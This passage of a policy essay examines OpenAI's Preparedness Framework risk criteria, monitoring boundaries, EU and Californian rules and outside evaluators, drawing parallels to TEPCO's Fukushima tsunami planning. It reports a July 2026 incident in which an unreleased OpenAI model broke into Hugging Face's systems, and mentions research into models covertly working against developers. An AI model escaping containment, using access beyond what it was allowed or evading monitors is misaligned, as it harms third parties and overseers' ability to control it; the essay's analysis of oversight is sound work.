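- It is net new, in that nobody could cause the same outcome with the tools of about 2021.
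- It is instantaneous or irremediable, so people would feel the harm at once or could not feasibly prevent it from following.

The first criterion is easier to meet than it sounds because it requires a pathway, but no minimum probability or previous occurrence. OpenAI notes that harms which have never happened may need significant safeguards. The criterion can cover such harms, which the tsunami method missed, but only if someone thinks of the pathway.

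Requiring a risk to be measurable makes sense for a company that wants to set clear thresholds, but it is harder to defend as a test of what is dangerous. A threat can be likely and severe before anyone knows how to test for it, and this criterion would then exclude it. OpenAI moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to a lower tier, Research Categories, partly because the threat models for them were not mature enough. The lower tier still has some effect. For example, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model with long-range autonomy also has high capabilities in a tracked category.

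Persuasion was not included in either tier. OpenAI said it did not fit the criteria and that other policies would deal with it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds only one technical reason for the exclusion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts that this requirement has some merit, since people can sometimes repair a harm after it starts. But he objects that a company should track a risk long before it becomes a problem, because if it waits, it may respond too late.

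People inside the company make all these decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, approves the threat models and recommends safeguards. Senior management can reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI consults outside experts "where appropriate".

### A listed danger that still got through

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model that the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The threat list already included this danger, since the 2025 framework warns that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy could bypass the sandboxes and monitoring meant to contain it.

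The gap appeared when OpenAI decided where to apply its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the training of frontier models by reinforcement learning, which the company considered the highest-risk work. It did not cover every training run or every other use of a model with tools. OpenAI had in effect drawn a second, narrower boundary inside the first. It has since widened the monitoring, which uses roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the work it monitors. This helps explain why a company might want a narrow boundary.

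The framework was also slower to change than the models. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update it again before any model reached the Critical level, where safeguards must be in place during development. On 18 August 2026 it had still not done so, although early evidence suggested that a model called Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed this two weeks later in *Path to Astra*. In the meantime it had slowed some of its work, including a two-week pause in training models for release. OpenAI could still be cautious under the old framework, but it had to decide what precautions were needed while it was developing the model.

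### What outsiders can add to the list

Law has already widened OpenAI's list of risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that every developer who signs its safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks themselves. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet this code and a Californian law. The framework therefore includes manipulation, a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

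The addition has had a limited effect so far. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand. This may be right for influence operations, which are easier to see in real use than in a laboratory. But the lack of tiers means that an outside body can add a threat to the list without establishing a threshold at which the company has to act.

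California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people could count under the law but would fall well below the severity OpenAI chose for its own framework. The act requires large developers to publish how they assess such risks and how they use third parties to do it, but not to submit their threat lists to an independent auditor.

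The European code goes further by expecting signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find a suitable evaluator. These evaluators can discover that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought, but whether they can test for a new kind of danger depends on what the developer asks them to examine. In its governance framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside experts' views on its risk assessments.

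ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire much closer access, letting them examine its internal models and systems. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has the task closest to checking a threat list, which is to look for what is missing from OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

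This improves on the arrangement at Fukushima, where the regulator did not review TEPCO's 2002 work. Evaluators who can see training data and talk to researchers may notice dangers that nobody inside the company has considered. But OpenAI chose the four firms and agreed the scope of their work with them, and under the reported terms an evaluator cannot add a threat that OpenAI must then guard against. An evaluator who reached an alarming estimate, as TEPCO's engineers did in 2008, could publish it, but OpenAI would still decide whether to act on it.

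Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI also proposed shared thresholds for how capable systems may become before safeguards improve, starting with how reliably developers can monitor them. One reason the company gave was that it had lost ground to competitors through its own pause in September. Common thresholds would make it easier for one company to be careful without falling behind. But Japan's power companies also had a common standard, and TEPCO kept its old tsunami height while it waited for the group that wrote the standard to study the new one.
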